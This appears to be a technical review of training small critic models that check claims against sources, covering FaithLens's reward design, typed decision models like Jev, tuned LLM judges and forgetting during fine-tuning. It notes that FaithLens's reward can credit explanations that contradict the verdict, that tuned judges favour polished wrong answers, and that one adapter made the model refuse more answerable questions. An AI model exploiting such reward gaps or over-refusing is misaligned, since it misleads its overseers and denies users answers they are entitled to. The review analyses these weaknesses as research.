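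Results from larger models vary a lot. ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter critic that can either reason first or answer directly, was equally accurate both ways in its developers' tests, according to Si and colleagues. Si and colleagues' own model averaged 82.6 macro-F1 on twelve test sets after fine-tuning on reasoning, explanations and verdicts. The same base model averaged 79.1 when fine-tuned on verdicts alone, despite having more than four times as many examples. The examples with explanations had also been filtered to remove doubtful labels, so the added text accounts for only part of the 3.5-point difference. Bai and colleagues reported a gain of nearly 14 points.

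The two largest gains from written reasoning come from experiments where training on verdicts alone barely helped or hurt the critic. Writing out its reasoning may keep a critic from learning shortcuts such as matching words. Where training on verdicts alone already works, reasoning seems to add a few points at most.

In tests, Rao and colleagues' critic was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. With very short reasoning, the critic tended to accept claims after a superficial match, and with very long reasoning it rejected too many. They don't conclude that length causes the errors, since harder claims also lead to longer reasoning. Even with reasoning, the critic was poor at arithmetic. It was right on 52.2% of claims made from school maths problems, where guessing gives 50%.

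### How FaithLens learns to explain

FaithLens starts from Llama-3.1-8B and uses 52,268 public examples, which include the constructed documents and news examples from *MiniCheck*. Si and colleagues set aside 16,714 of them for reinforcement learning and prepared the other 35,554 for fine-tuning, in these stages:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, reads each document and claim and writes its reasoning, an explanation for the user, and a verdict.
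2. A label filter discards the example if that verdict differs from the dataset's label. This removes 14,258 examples.
3. An explanation filter asks whether the explanation makes untuned Llama-3.1-8B more confident of the right label than the reasoning alone does. If it doesn't, the example goes. This removes 4,363 more.
4. A diversity filter groups the examples by meaning and picks one representative from each of ten groups. It keeps an example only if showing it to Llama as a demonstration makes Llama more confident of the right label on at least five of the ten. This removes another 5,004.
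5. Llama-3.1-8B trains on the remaining 11,929 examples, learning to write the reasoning, the explanation and the verdict in that order.
6. Reinforcement learning then continues on the 16,714 examples set aside at the start.

The label filter removed 40% of the examples, presumably a mix of badly labeled claims and hard ones, as with FenCE's filtering. Losing the hard claims seems to have done less harm than keeping the bad labels would have. Training without the label filter lowered the critic's average from 86.4 to 83.5, and training without any of the filters lowered it to 81.2.

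In the last stage, the model writes seven outputs for each document and claim, and each output earns a reward

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{explanation}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Each part is 1 or 0. $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required sections. $R_{\text{explanation}}$ is 1 if a separate, untuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B gives the right verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation. Si and colleagues call this copy the novice.

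The training method, GRPO, compares the seven outputs with one another. In its usual form, output $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Outputs with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If five outputs earn 3 points and two earn only the point for format, training favours the five. If all seven earn the same reward, there is nothing to choose between them, so claims the critic always gets right teach it nothing further. An extra penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

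This objective avoids the length problem in fine-tuning, because the verdict is worth one point however long the explanation is. That may be part of the reason reinforcement learning raised the critic's average score from 82.6 to 86.4. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the teacher model that wrote the explanations, scored 84.4 on the same tests.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always help. Rao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO on their 1-billion-parameter model, with rewards for the format and the verdict but none for the explanation. The reasoning-trained critic they started from fell from 78.1% to 74.2% accuracy and increasingly accepted claims that reused the document's wording. They trained for only 400 steps and don't treat the result as conclusive about the method. FaithLens used a larger model and rewarded explanations, but that reward can't account for most of the difference, since FaithLens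 still averaged 85.7 without it. Model size seems a more likely reason, because GRPO can only reinforce good outputs that the model already produces some of the time.

### What the explanation score measures

The explanation reward makes the explanations more useful. It raised their average GPT-4.1 rating for readability, helpfulness and informativeness from 84.7 to 90.4 out of 100. The critic's private reasoning scored only 75.5, so showing it to users is a poor substitute for writing an explanation. Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but GPT-4o's were somewhat more readable.

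None of these scores shows that an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the critic reached its verdict. The reward compares both the verdict and the novice's answer with the label, but it never checks that the explanation and the verdict agree. Suppose the critic correctly explains that the withdrawn patients were on placebo, then calls the claim supported. The explanation would still lead the novice to the right answer, and the output would earn 2 points out of 3.

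The novice can also reach the right answer when the explanation is poor, because it is given the document and the claim as well. An explanation that merely asserted "the claim is unsupported", or one with an invented quotation, could also lead it to the right answer. Using a more capable judge makes this problem worse. When Si and colleagues replaced the novice with DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the explanations' rating fell to 86.5, probably because the stronger model could work out the answer despite a bad explanation, which still received a point. GPT-4.1 rated only the explanations that accompanied correct verdicts, so the ratings don't cover the critic's explanations of its false alarms, which users will also have to read.

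A better test of faithfulness would be to remove the evidence the explanation cites. If the critic accepts "the trial enrolled 412 adults" and quotes the sentence with that number, deleting the sentence should make the critic reject the claim. If the verdict stays the same, the critic was relying on something else. The test works best on supported claims, because an unsupported claim usually remains unsupported after text is deleted from the source.

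### Typed decision models

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns probabilities and writes no text. Many others followed within weeks. A *typed decision model* takes three things:

- the *state*, which is the text to judge;
- one or more *typed questions*, each of which asks for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale;
- the *options*, which are the permitted answers to each question.

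For the trial summary, the state would be the source report. A question could be "What does the report establish about the claim that two treated patients withdrew?", with the options A (supported), B (contradicted) and C (unverified). The user supplies these options with the question, whereas an ordinary classifier's options are fixed in training. A developer could therefore add "partly supported" without retraining the model, but would need to test how well the model uses it.

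TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev works, but several open models follow the same procedure. The model reads the state, the question and the options in one forward pass, which means one run through its layers. At the end of the text, the pass produces a list of numbers, $h$, that encodes what the model has read. Each option $k$ has its own list of weights, $w_k$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the option a score, $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

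$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the scores for A, B and C are 1, 3 and 0, and the temperature $T$ is 1, the model gives B ("contradicted") a probability of 84%. At a temperature of 2, the same scores give 63%. Changing the temperature never changes which option is most likely. Developers set it after training, using examples with known answers, so that verdicts with a probability of 84% are right about 84% of the time.

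The training objective is the cross-entropy from earlier, applied to these options. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) trains open models this way, with an adapter on an otherwise frozen language model. It also shows that a model can answer several questions about one text in a single pass, which was as accurate as asking them separately and 1.6 times faster. This suits a critic, which can read the source once and check every claim in the summary against it.

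### Old vocabulary weights or a new output head

A language model already has weights for predicting every token in its vocabulary, including the letters "A", "B" and "C". If the options are labeled with letters, the developer can reuse those letters' weights as the option weights $w_k$. Otherwise, the developer can add a new *output head*, a small set of weights trained to score the options.

Rastogi compared the existing letter weights with four new heads, which had between 0.26 million and 27.3 million weights of their own. All five versions used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model and the same 15 sources of training data. On new examples from those sources, the letter weights were right 81.6% of the time and the new heads between 81.3% and 82.0%. The five versions were also within one percentage point of one another on SNLI and MNLI, two sources of entailment questions, which are the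 closest of the 15 to a critic's work.

On five sources that none of the versions had trained on, the letter weights averaged 79.4%, against 76.1% to 78.0% for the other versions. Their whole lead over the best new head came from Belebele, a reading test whose options are labelled A to D. Without it, that head would have averaged 80.9% and the letter weights 80.2%. When Rastogi replaced the letters with symbols, the letter weights' accuracy on Belebele fell from 76.1% to 59.3%. The model had apparently learned from ordinary text how lettered multiple-choice questions work, which wouldn't necessarily help it check claims.

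The size of the underlying model mattered much more than the type of head. Moving from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, with the same kind of head, raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.9% on the training sources and from 78.0% to 88.9% on the others. Each version had only one training run, so the small differences between heads may be chance, but the 11-point gain on the other sources is unlikely to be. Geuter and colleagues similarly found that training only a head on a frozen model gave no improvement, while training an adapter and leaving the letter weights unchanged worked about as well as training both. It is therefore better to use a larger model and train an adapter than to build an elaborate head.

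Leaving out the text doesn't make a model more accurate either. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. Only five compared a typed model with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model, and none showed that the typed output itself improved accuracy. Typed output is clearly faster and cheaper, though.

### How well typed models check support

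In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five typed models on 2,675 answers and summaries with their sources, and compared them with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI. They asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict and a probability but no explanation. The table shows the two best typed models.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 checks | Average time |
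|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | \$0.03 | 0.34 s |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | \$0.08 | 0.28 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | \$4.10 | 2.00 s |

The three models are equally accurate overall but make very different errors. Perplexity Decider rarely flags a sound text but misses nearly a third of the faulty ones, while GPT-6 Sol misses few faulty texts but flags more than a quarter of the sound ones. Changing the cut-off would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The other three typed models scored between 64.0% and 75.8%, so a typed model is not necessarily a good one.

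Typed models did worse on tasks that need more reasoning. The best of them trailed GPT-6 Sol by about 4 points at finding contradictions within a text and by about 8 at checking whether an answer followed its instructions. Tang and Zheng also cite a test in which models checked statements against contracts, where Jev scored 5.8 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest that one reason for such gaps may be that typed models don't write out intermediate steps. Checking a summary that condenses several passages of a contract might need those steps.

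The wording of the options can also change the verdict. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but kept each option's written definition. Jev's ability to rank the right cases higher fell from 0.815 to 0.581, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Jev was evidently responding to the names as well as the definitions. A developer should give the options plain, accurate names and try several wordings before relying on the probabilities.

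A typed model can't quote its evidence, but a developer could number the source sentences and ask which ones bear on the claim. This is unreliable when the evidence is in more than one place. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three typed models ten passages and asked which ones showed whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older. The answer needs both players' birth dates, which are in separate passages. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability above 0.9 and Sharapova's less than 0.1. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but the models could have split them equally, with 0.5 for each passage.

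Differences in relevance don't fully explain the imbalance. When Munot offered five identical copies of one correct option, the gap between the highest and lowest probability averaged between 17 and 79 points, depending on the model and dataset. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each passage didn't solve the problem, because even the best cut-off found exactly the right passages for fewer than 30% of the questions. The rankings were more useful, since both correct passages ranked above all the others in 70% to 85% of the lists like the tennis one. A critic should therefore keep the few highest-ranked sentences as evidence rather than every sentence above some probability.

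### Choosing an output for each use

For filtering at scale, a probability is usually enough. At the rates in the table, checking a million summaries would cost about \$34 with Perplexity Decider, \$83 with Jev and \$4,100 with GPT-6 Sol. Small critics that write text can also be cheap. Si and colleagues estimate that 1,200 checks cost about \$0.10 with FaithLens on a rented graphics processor, against \$15.30 with GPT-5.2. The FaithLens figure works out to roughly \$83 per million checks, the same as Jev, although the texts were different and FaithLens checked single claims. Speed and the ease of changing the question are stronger reasons than cost to use a typed model.

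A developer can also have the critic reason only when it seems necessary. Geuter and colleagues had their model reason when it was unsure of its first answer, which happened on 16.5% of questions. On their own test of general decisions, this raised a combined score for accuracy and calibration from 89.0 to 92.5. But uncertainty is an imperfect guide. Hobbs and Hinson report that Do Rosario and Atef passed a typed model's uncertain cases to a larger language model, using 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and that the savings depended on how many claims they passed on rather than on the confidence signal. Passing on only the uncertain cases also leaves the critic's confident mistakes unchecked, so the developer should send a random sample of its confident verdicts for checking too.

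People who have to correct a summary need a full critique only of the claims that the critic flags. A typed model can check every claim and a text-writing critic can then explain the flagged ones, which limits how much text has to be generated. The cut-off should be set to flag too many claims rather than too few, because the second critic can reject a false alarm but never receives an error that the first one missed. If their verdicts differ, a person should see both, since a critic that has to explain a flag that contradicts its own verdict may invent a reason. Ordinary code can catch invented quotations with very little computation, as in Pavlíček and colleagues' system.

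When the critic's feedback goes to a generator, a number is enough for picking the best of several drafts or supplying a reward during training. A probability is better than a label because it can rank two drafts that would both pass. To revise a draft, the generator needs a critique, but it can be shorter than one written for a person. The claim, the verdict and the relevant source sentence may be enough, and a critic that writes less runs faster on each draft.

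## What narrow tuning gains and what it costs in general ability

Tuning makes models better at checking whether evidence supports an answer. FenCE, for example, scored 8.3 points higher on LLM-AggreFact than the untuned Llama model it started from. Losses are harder to see, because developers mostly test the skill they trained. Properly measuring either gains or losses requires comparing the tuned model with its untuned base. Many published comparisons instead compare a small tuned judge with a large general model such as GPT-4, which mixes the effects of tuning and size.

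### How much tuning adds

Tuning a model to answer in a new format seems to add much less accuracy than tuning it on labelled examples of one task. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested both kinds of tuning in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They took 24 language-processing papers, most of which had trained a model for a single task, and tried replacing those models with typed decision models such as Jev.

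One of these, Clef, can be compared directly with Qwen3.8-27B, the open general model Cloudflare built it from. Both models answered the same questions on 13 tasks. For Qwen, Šuppa and Kopčan read the answers from the probabilities it gave to one token per option. They also used labelled examples to fit a small statistical model to each model's probabilities, which corrects consistent errors such as choosing one option too often. Qwen scored a median of 1.7 points lower than Clef, and Clef's lead was statistically significant on only one task. Qwen's probabilities are therefore nearly as informative as Clef's, but this comparison did not test how the two would perform from a plain prompt.

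For the second kind of tuning, they trained an adapter for Qwen3.8-27B on 500 labelled examples of each task, and used more examples to choose the settings. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the adapter closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev with a plain prompt and the original paper's method, which had the full training set. Using the same labels to improve Jev's questions and adjust its probabilities closed 72%. With only a prompt, Jev matched the paper's method on 4 of the 38 test sets where that method had trained on the paper's labels.

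Labeled examples help partly because they teach conventions that a label's name leaves out. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. "Supported" also depends on a convention, since datasets differ on whether a partly supported claim counts.

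The 13 tasks include judging the stance of tweets, grading essays and classifying edits to scientific papers, but none is support checking. The closest is INLI, an entailment test with four possible verdicts. Jev scored 77% on it with a prompt, a small text classifier tuned on 500 labels scored 86%, and the original paper's fully trained model scored 92%. This suggests that tuning on labels would help a support critic too. FenCE's results show this more directly.

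Šuppa and Kopčan tried only prompts in their tests of whether summaries are factual. In one test, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, against 65.7% for FENICE, a summary checker unrelated to FenCE. We can learn little about tuning from this result, because FENICE hadn't trained on the dataset's labels and the comparison used a weaker version of FENICE.

A general model can also reason before it answers, which a decision model can't. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) found that Clef scored 9.35 to 10.68 points below Qwen3.8-27B on 1,273 medical exam questions when Qwen was allowed to reason. The exam tests medical knowledge and reasoning without giving a source to read, so the gap may well be smaller for checking whether evidence supports an answer. The clearer benefit of a decision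 model is its lower price. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning matched or beat Jev on four of seven political-science tasks but cost 2.35 to 5.41 times as much per decision.

### What tuned judges lost in 2024

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence that narrow tuning reduces general ability. Huang and colleagues tested four open models that other researchers had tuned to judge the quality of chatbot answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. Each did well on its own test set. They then tested each judge on the others' test sets and on MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations.

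| Judge | Choosing the better of two answers | Scoring one answer (correlation) | Judging conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 68.2% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM | 69.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J | 72.2% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus | 29.0% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at scoring single answers but was by far the worst at choosing between two. The format caused part of this failure. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy was 45.3%, still well below that of the other judges.

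Changing the judges' instructions also made almost no difference to their accuracy. In a test from the HaluEval dataset, the closest of Huang and colleagues' tests to support checking, the judges had to decide whether a summary contained made-up information. Auto-J was right 53.1% of the time when the prompt told it to judge factual accuracy, and 53.5% with its original prompt about general quality. Prometheus scored 44.5% and 46.6%, while GPT-4 scored 72.0%.

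Asking JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict didn't work either. In tests by Huang and colleagues, both kept to their original output format. The same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the human-labelled comparisons in PandaLM's test set from 64.4% to 70.0%.

The most worrying result for a critic is that the tuned judges tended to prefer polished answers to correct ones. LLMBar, another test set, includes pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On the four groups of such pairs, the tuned judges chose the right answer between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. A critic with this bias would tend to approve well-written errors, which a reader is also likely to miss.

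Huang and colleagues concluded that tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge, on the same four sets of training data. It came close to the larger models on three of the four test sets. On JudgeLM's test, its verdicts were also much more similar to those of a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the same data than to GPT-4's. The larger judges' extra abilities apparently contributed little.

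These numbers don't show how much of the judges' weakness came from tuning. Huang and colleagues compared the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not with the small 2023 models they were tuned from. An untuned Llama model of that size might also have preferred the polished wrong answers. The judges had also learned to rate general quality, usually without a source to check against. A critic trained to compare claims with evidence should be less likely to reward style, although it could still learn to ignore new instructions.

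### Later tests of tuned judges

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a judge works when the models it judges improve. They collected answers to olympiad-style maths problems from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of them, and from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They tuned three models as judges on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers.

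Some of that drop came from outdated training data rather than from better models making subtler mistakes, because judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers. These judges also did well on the older answers. A developer should therefore refresh a critic's training data with errors from current generators. Singh and colleagues also found that the judges did somewhat worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models.

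*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained adapters for two Qwen models to read the record of an AI agent's work and find the step where it went wrong. Tuning raised the models' accuracy from 5.5% and 51.4% to nearly 100%. When the researchers changed the records so that the agent's task continued for longer, but left the step with the error as it was, the tuned models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. The models had come to depend on where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which a test set built like the training data could not have revealed.

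However, tuning can make a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the tuned judge M-Prometheus-3B had an inconsistency score of 0.245, less than half the 0.530 of its untuned base, Qwen2.5-3B. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. But this comparison is between a tuned model and its own base, unlike those in Huang and colleagues' results.

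### How much general ability a model forgets

The studies above tested judging. Two from late 2026 measured what tuning does to a model's other abilities, and they seem to disagree.

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 tuned models with the models they came from. Others had tuned eight for maths and eight for coding, and Tang and colleagues trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from a description. The tuned models were much better at their own tasks. On a set of hard maths problems, for instance, the average score rose from 11.3% to 56.0%. But their scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average.

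Some of these losses would matter for a critic. The coding models fully obeyed the formatting instructions in 45.1% of prompts, down from 75.0%. Their score on SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about a passage, including some the passage can't answer, fell from 86.1% to 62.5%. That drop is relevant because much of a support critic's job is recognising that a passage doesn't contain something.

The nutrition models lost the most. Like a critic, they learned to return one kind of answer in one format. They tended to return a nutrient estimate even for prompts unrelated to food, such as "Hello, world!". They identified such prompts 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for their untuned base models. They also almost always replied in English to meal descriptions in other languages. A critic tuned just as narrowly might give a verdict on a question, a greeting or a claim with no source attached.

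The 33.2-point average depends heavily on these three models. It is an unweighted average over eleven measures, and the two from the nutrition models each fell by more than 75 points. The other nine still had a large average loss of 23.7 points.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting comes from poorly chosen training settings. The most important setting is the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B at many learning rates on chemistry questions, choosing software tools, and US bar exam questions. Before and after each run, they tested nine general abilities, including coding, maths, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

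Settings with nearly the same gain could differ widely in what the model forgot. On the chemistry questions, the setting with the highest score gained 36.8 points and lost 8.5 points of general ability. Another setting gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Joshi and colleagues found it by choosing the setting with the highest sum

$$U = (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}) + (G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}})$$

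where $N$ is the score on the new task and $G$ the average score on the general abilities. Ordinary tuning maximises only the first bracket, so it will accept a large loss in the second for a tiny gain.

The bar exam was the exception, as even the best setting gained 23.3 points on it but lost 9.9 in general ability. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. A better learning rate therefore doesn't always avoid the trade-off, and a developer can't know in advance whether support checking will behave like the chemistry questions or the bar exam.

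Scores fell most on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, maths solutions or text that follows an instruction. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model may keep the knowledge but have trouble expressing it, though they haven't tested this.

Differences in design explain much of the disagreement between the two studies:

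- Tang and colleagues mostly used popular models that others had already released, whose developers were presumably trying to raise maths and coding scores. Joshi and colleagues trained their own and chose settings that also protected general ability.
- Nearly all of Tang and colleagues' general tests require a written answer. Four of Joshi and colleagues' nine categories are multiple choice, which lowers their average loss.
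- The released maths and coding models had changed a great deal, as their scores show. Joshi and colleagues made only two passes through each training set.

A model can therefore lose 33.2 points when nobody guards against forgetting, while careful tuning can keep the loss smaller on some tasks. A developer who picks a critic's settings only by its checking score is closer to the first case.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

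In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven tasks in a row. With supervised fine-tuning, its score on MMMU, a broad test of college-level knowledge, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. With reinforcement learning instead, it rose to 54.2%.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, which should require smaller changes than imitating text it would almost never have written. Lai and colleagues add that the model learns little this way from examples far too hard for it, because all its attempts fail. They also found that the extra penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point wasn't the main cause.

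A weakness of this comparison is that Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning (0.00001) than for reinforcement learning (0.000001). The two methods often need different rates, so this isn't a mistake, but Joshi and colleagues' results show that a tenfold difference could account for much of the forgetting. In one of their experiments, with Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning at a well-chosen rate taught the model as much as reinforcement learning did and caused almost no forgetting.

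Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. On the bar exam, this gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, both better than supervised fine-tuning. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but here too the model forgot a lot when they chose the settings by the new task alone. Learning from its own outputs therefore seems to reduce a model's forgetting, but probably by less than it appears from the MMMU scores. In a critic like FaithLens, which had supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning may cause little further forgetting, but it has no obvious way to restore abilities lost in the first stage.

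### Ways to limit the loss

**Lower learning rates** are the simplest remedy, because they need no new data or second model, but each setting tried requires its own training run and tests. Joshi and colleagues offer a shortcut that starts with the smallest batch size (the number of examples per training step) and a middling learning rate. If general ability falls by more than 2 points, the developer tries lower rates, and otherwise higher ones. This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for the chemistry and tool tasks, and one that was 2.7 points worse than the best for the bar exam. The general tests are necessary because neither the training loss nor how far the weights moved distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others.

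**Mixing in general data** means training on ordinary instructions, conversations and maths problems alongside the checking examples. Lai and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. Their model averaged 62.9% accuracy when it trained on all seven tasks together, and 54.0% when it learned them one after another by supervised fine-tuning. But every task in that test was also in the mix, so the result doesn't show that mixing protects abilities the mix leaves out. Developers of open models rarely publish all their training data, so someone tuning such a model has to guess what to include. For a critic, the most useful additions are probably checking examples with varied rules and output formats, because Huang and colleagues' judges each learned from a fixed prompt.

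**Adapters** can be switched off to restore the original model. In a common type called LoRA, the tuned model replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices, and training changes only those. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the narrow side of $B$ and $A$ is 8, the adapter adds about 65,500 weights to the matrix's 16.8 million, or 0.4%.

IBM's Granite library uses this design for checking. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five adapters for one 8-billion-parameter model, Granite 3.2. The hallucination adapter takes a conversation and its source passages and gives each sentence of the last answer a range, such as 0.1 to 0.2, for how well the passages support it. The citation adapter lists the source sentences behind each sentence of an answer, and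 it works on answers from any model. A developer could use the hallucination adapter to flag a sentence, the citation adapter to look for evidence, and the plain Granite model to write the explanation, with only one large model in memory.

The hallucination adapter scored an F1 of 72.2 on question answering in RAGTruth, a benchmark of human-labelled answers. F1 combines the share of flags that are right (67.6% here) with the share of faulty answers caught (77.4%). A tuned Llama-2-13B scored 68.2, and GPT-4-turbo with only a prompt scored 45.6. Danilevsky and colleagues give no score for untuned Granite on this test.

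They do compare a third adapter, which decides whether the source passages can answer a user's question, with its base model. The untuned model recognised only 8% of unanswerable questions, and the adapter raised this to 37%. It also lowered the share of answerable questions that the model accepted from 97% to 88%. The adapter made Granite more cautious about every question, so some users got no answer when they could have had a good one. Developers can leave the adapter off in applications where this is a bad trade-off.

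Switching an adapter off restores the model's general abilities but removes its checking skill. This is a problem when a request needs both, such as "check this summary, but treat the table headings as evidence and explain the errors in French".

Tang and colleagues address that problem by **letting the untuned model answer last**. The tuned model replies first. Its untuned base then reads the request and the reply, which it is told to treat as helpful unless it contains a concrete error, and writes the final answer. On average, this kept 92.0% of the gain from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. For example, the coding models' score for following formatting instructions recovered from 45.1% to 74.8%. A second pass alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the base model gained little from rereading its own reply on the nutrition task.

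An adapter would let one set of weights act first as the critic, with the adapter on, and then as the base model, with it off. The method has to generate text a second time, often at greater length, so it makes most sense for claims the critic has already flagged. Tang and colleagues didn't test it on support checking. The base model might defer to a wrong verdict, or overrule a right one because it is worse at checking.

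**Passing uncertain cases to a general model** leaves the critic as narrow as before but uses it less outside its range. Huang and colleagues measured a judge's uncertainty by its entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in its output and $p_t(v)$ is the probability it gives to token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They subtracted the entropy of the untuned base, hoping to isolate the confidence that came from tuning, and sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average over four test sets rose from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 that GPT-4 scored alone. Subtracting the base's entropy made little difference, so a developer can skip that step and avoid running a second model.

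Half the cases still went to the expensive model, which limits the savings. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the method on the polished wrong answers, where a judge fooled by good writing may be quite confident.

### When the loss matters

A critic that only returns a verdict doesn't need most of the abilities that tuning damages. If it reads the same kind of source every day, applies one fixed rule and outputs "supported" or a probability, it can lose the ability to write code or chat in French without doing its job worse. Joshi and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores hold up better than written answers, which is reassuring because giving a verdict is much like answering a multiple-choice question.

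A fixed output doesn't remove all the risk, however. Huang and colleagues' judges failed on verdicts as well as on text when the rule or the kind of input changed. A hospital might start by checking summaries of discharge letters and later add radiology reports, or decide that rounded doses should no longer pass. The critic would still return a verdict in the usual format, with no sign that it was applying the old rule.

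Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Narrow Decision Models*. They work at Softplan, a Brazilian software company, and describe a small model that sorts court communications and runs on the user's own computers. In their account, a narrow model gives an organisation privacy, control over versions and costs, and training in its own language and categories. However, each domain requires separate training, and they say a general model is the better tool outside the decisions theirs has learned.

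They reduce the problem by having the model read a description of every option instead of memorising a fixed list, so it can work with a new organisation chart without retraining. The same idea would suit a critic whose definition of "supported" might change. The evidence for their model is still limited. Its first version for real legal documents agreed with an existing language-model classifier on 91% of them, which measures agreement with another model rather than accuracy.

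The loss of general ability matters most for a critic that has to explain errors. It must quote the right passage, describe the mistake accurately and adapt to the reader, and Joshi and colleagues saw most of the damage in written answers. Training on critiques, as FaithLens does, preserves the ability to write explanations like those in the training data. It may not help when a user asks for a shorter explanation, a different language, or an answer to a follow-up question such as "would the claim be supported if it said 'about 400'?" The untuned base model would probably write better responses to these requests, if given the tuned critic's verdict and evidence.

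### Testing the model before and after tuning

A developer can find out what tuning changed by running the same tests on the untuned base model and every tuned version. The developer should settle on the tests before training starts, and should give the base model a carefully written prompt, a few examples and room to reason. Otherwise, the developer will credit tuning with any gains that a better prompt could have produced.

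| What to test | How | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Checking skill | New claims from the same kinds of source as the training data | Little or no gain over the base |
| New domains | Claims from a kind of source that training left out | The gain shrinks or turns into a loss |
| Changed rules | The same claim and source under two rules that require opposite verdicts | The same verdict under both |
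| Changed formats | A score instead of a label, or reasoning before the verdict | Output in the old format |
| Polished errors | Well-written unsupported claims and clumsy supported ones | Verdicts follow the writing |
| Unsuitable input | A question, a greeting, or a claim with no source | A confident verdict |
| Critiques | People compare the base's and the critic's explanations without knowing which is which | People prefer the base's |
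| General ability | Standard tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions | A fall of more than about 2 points |

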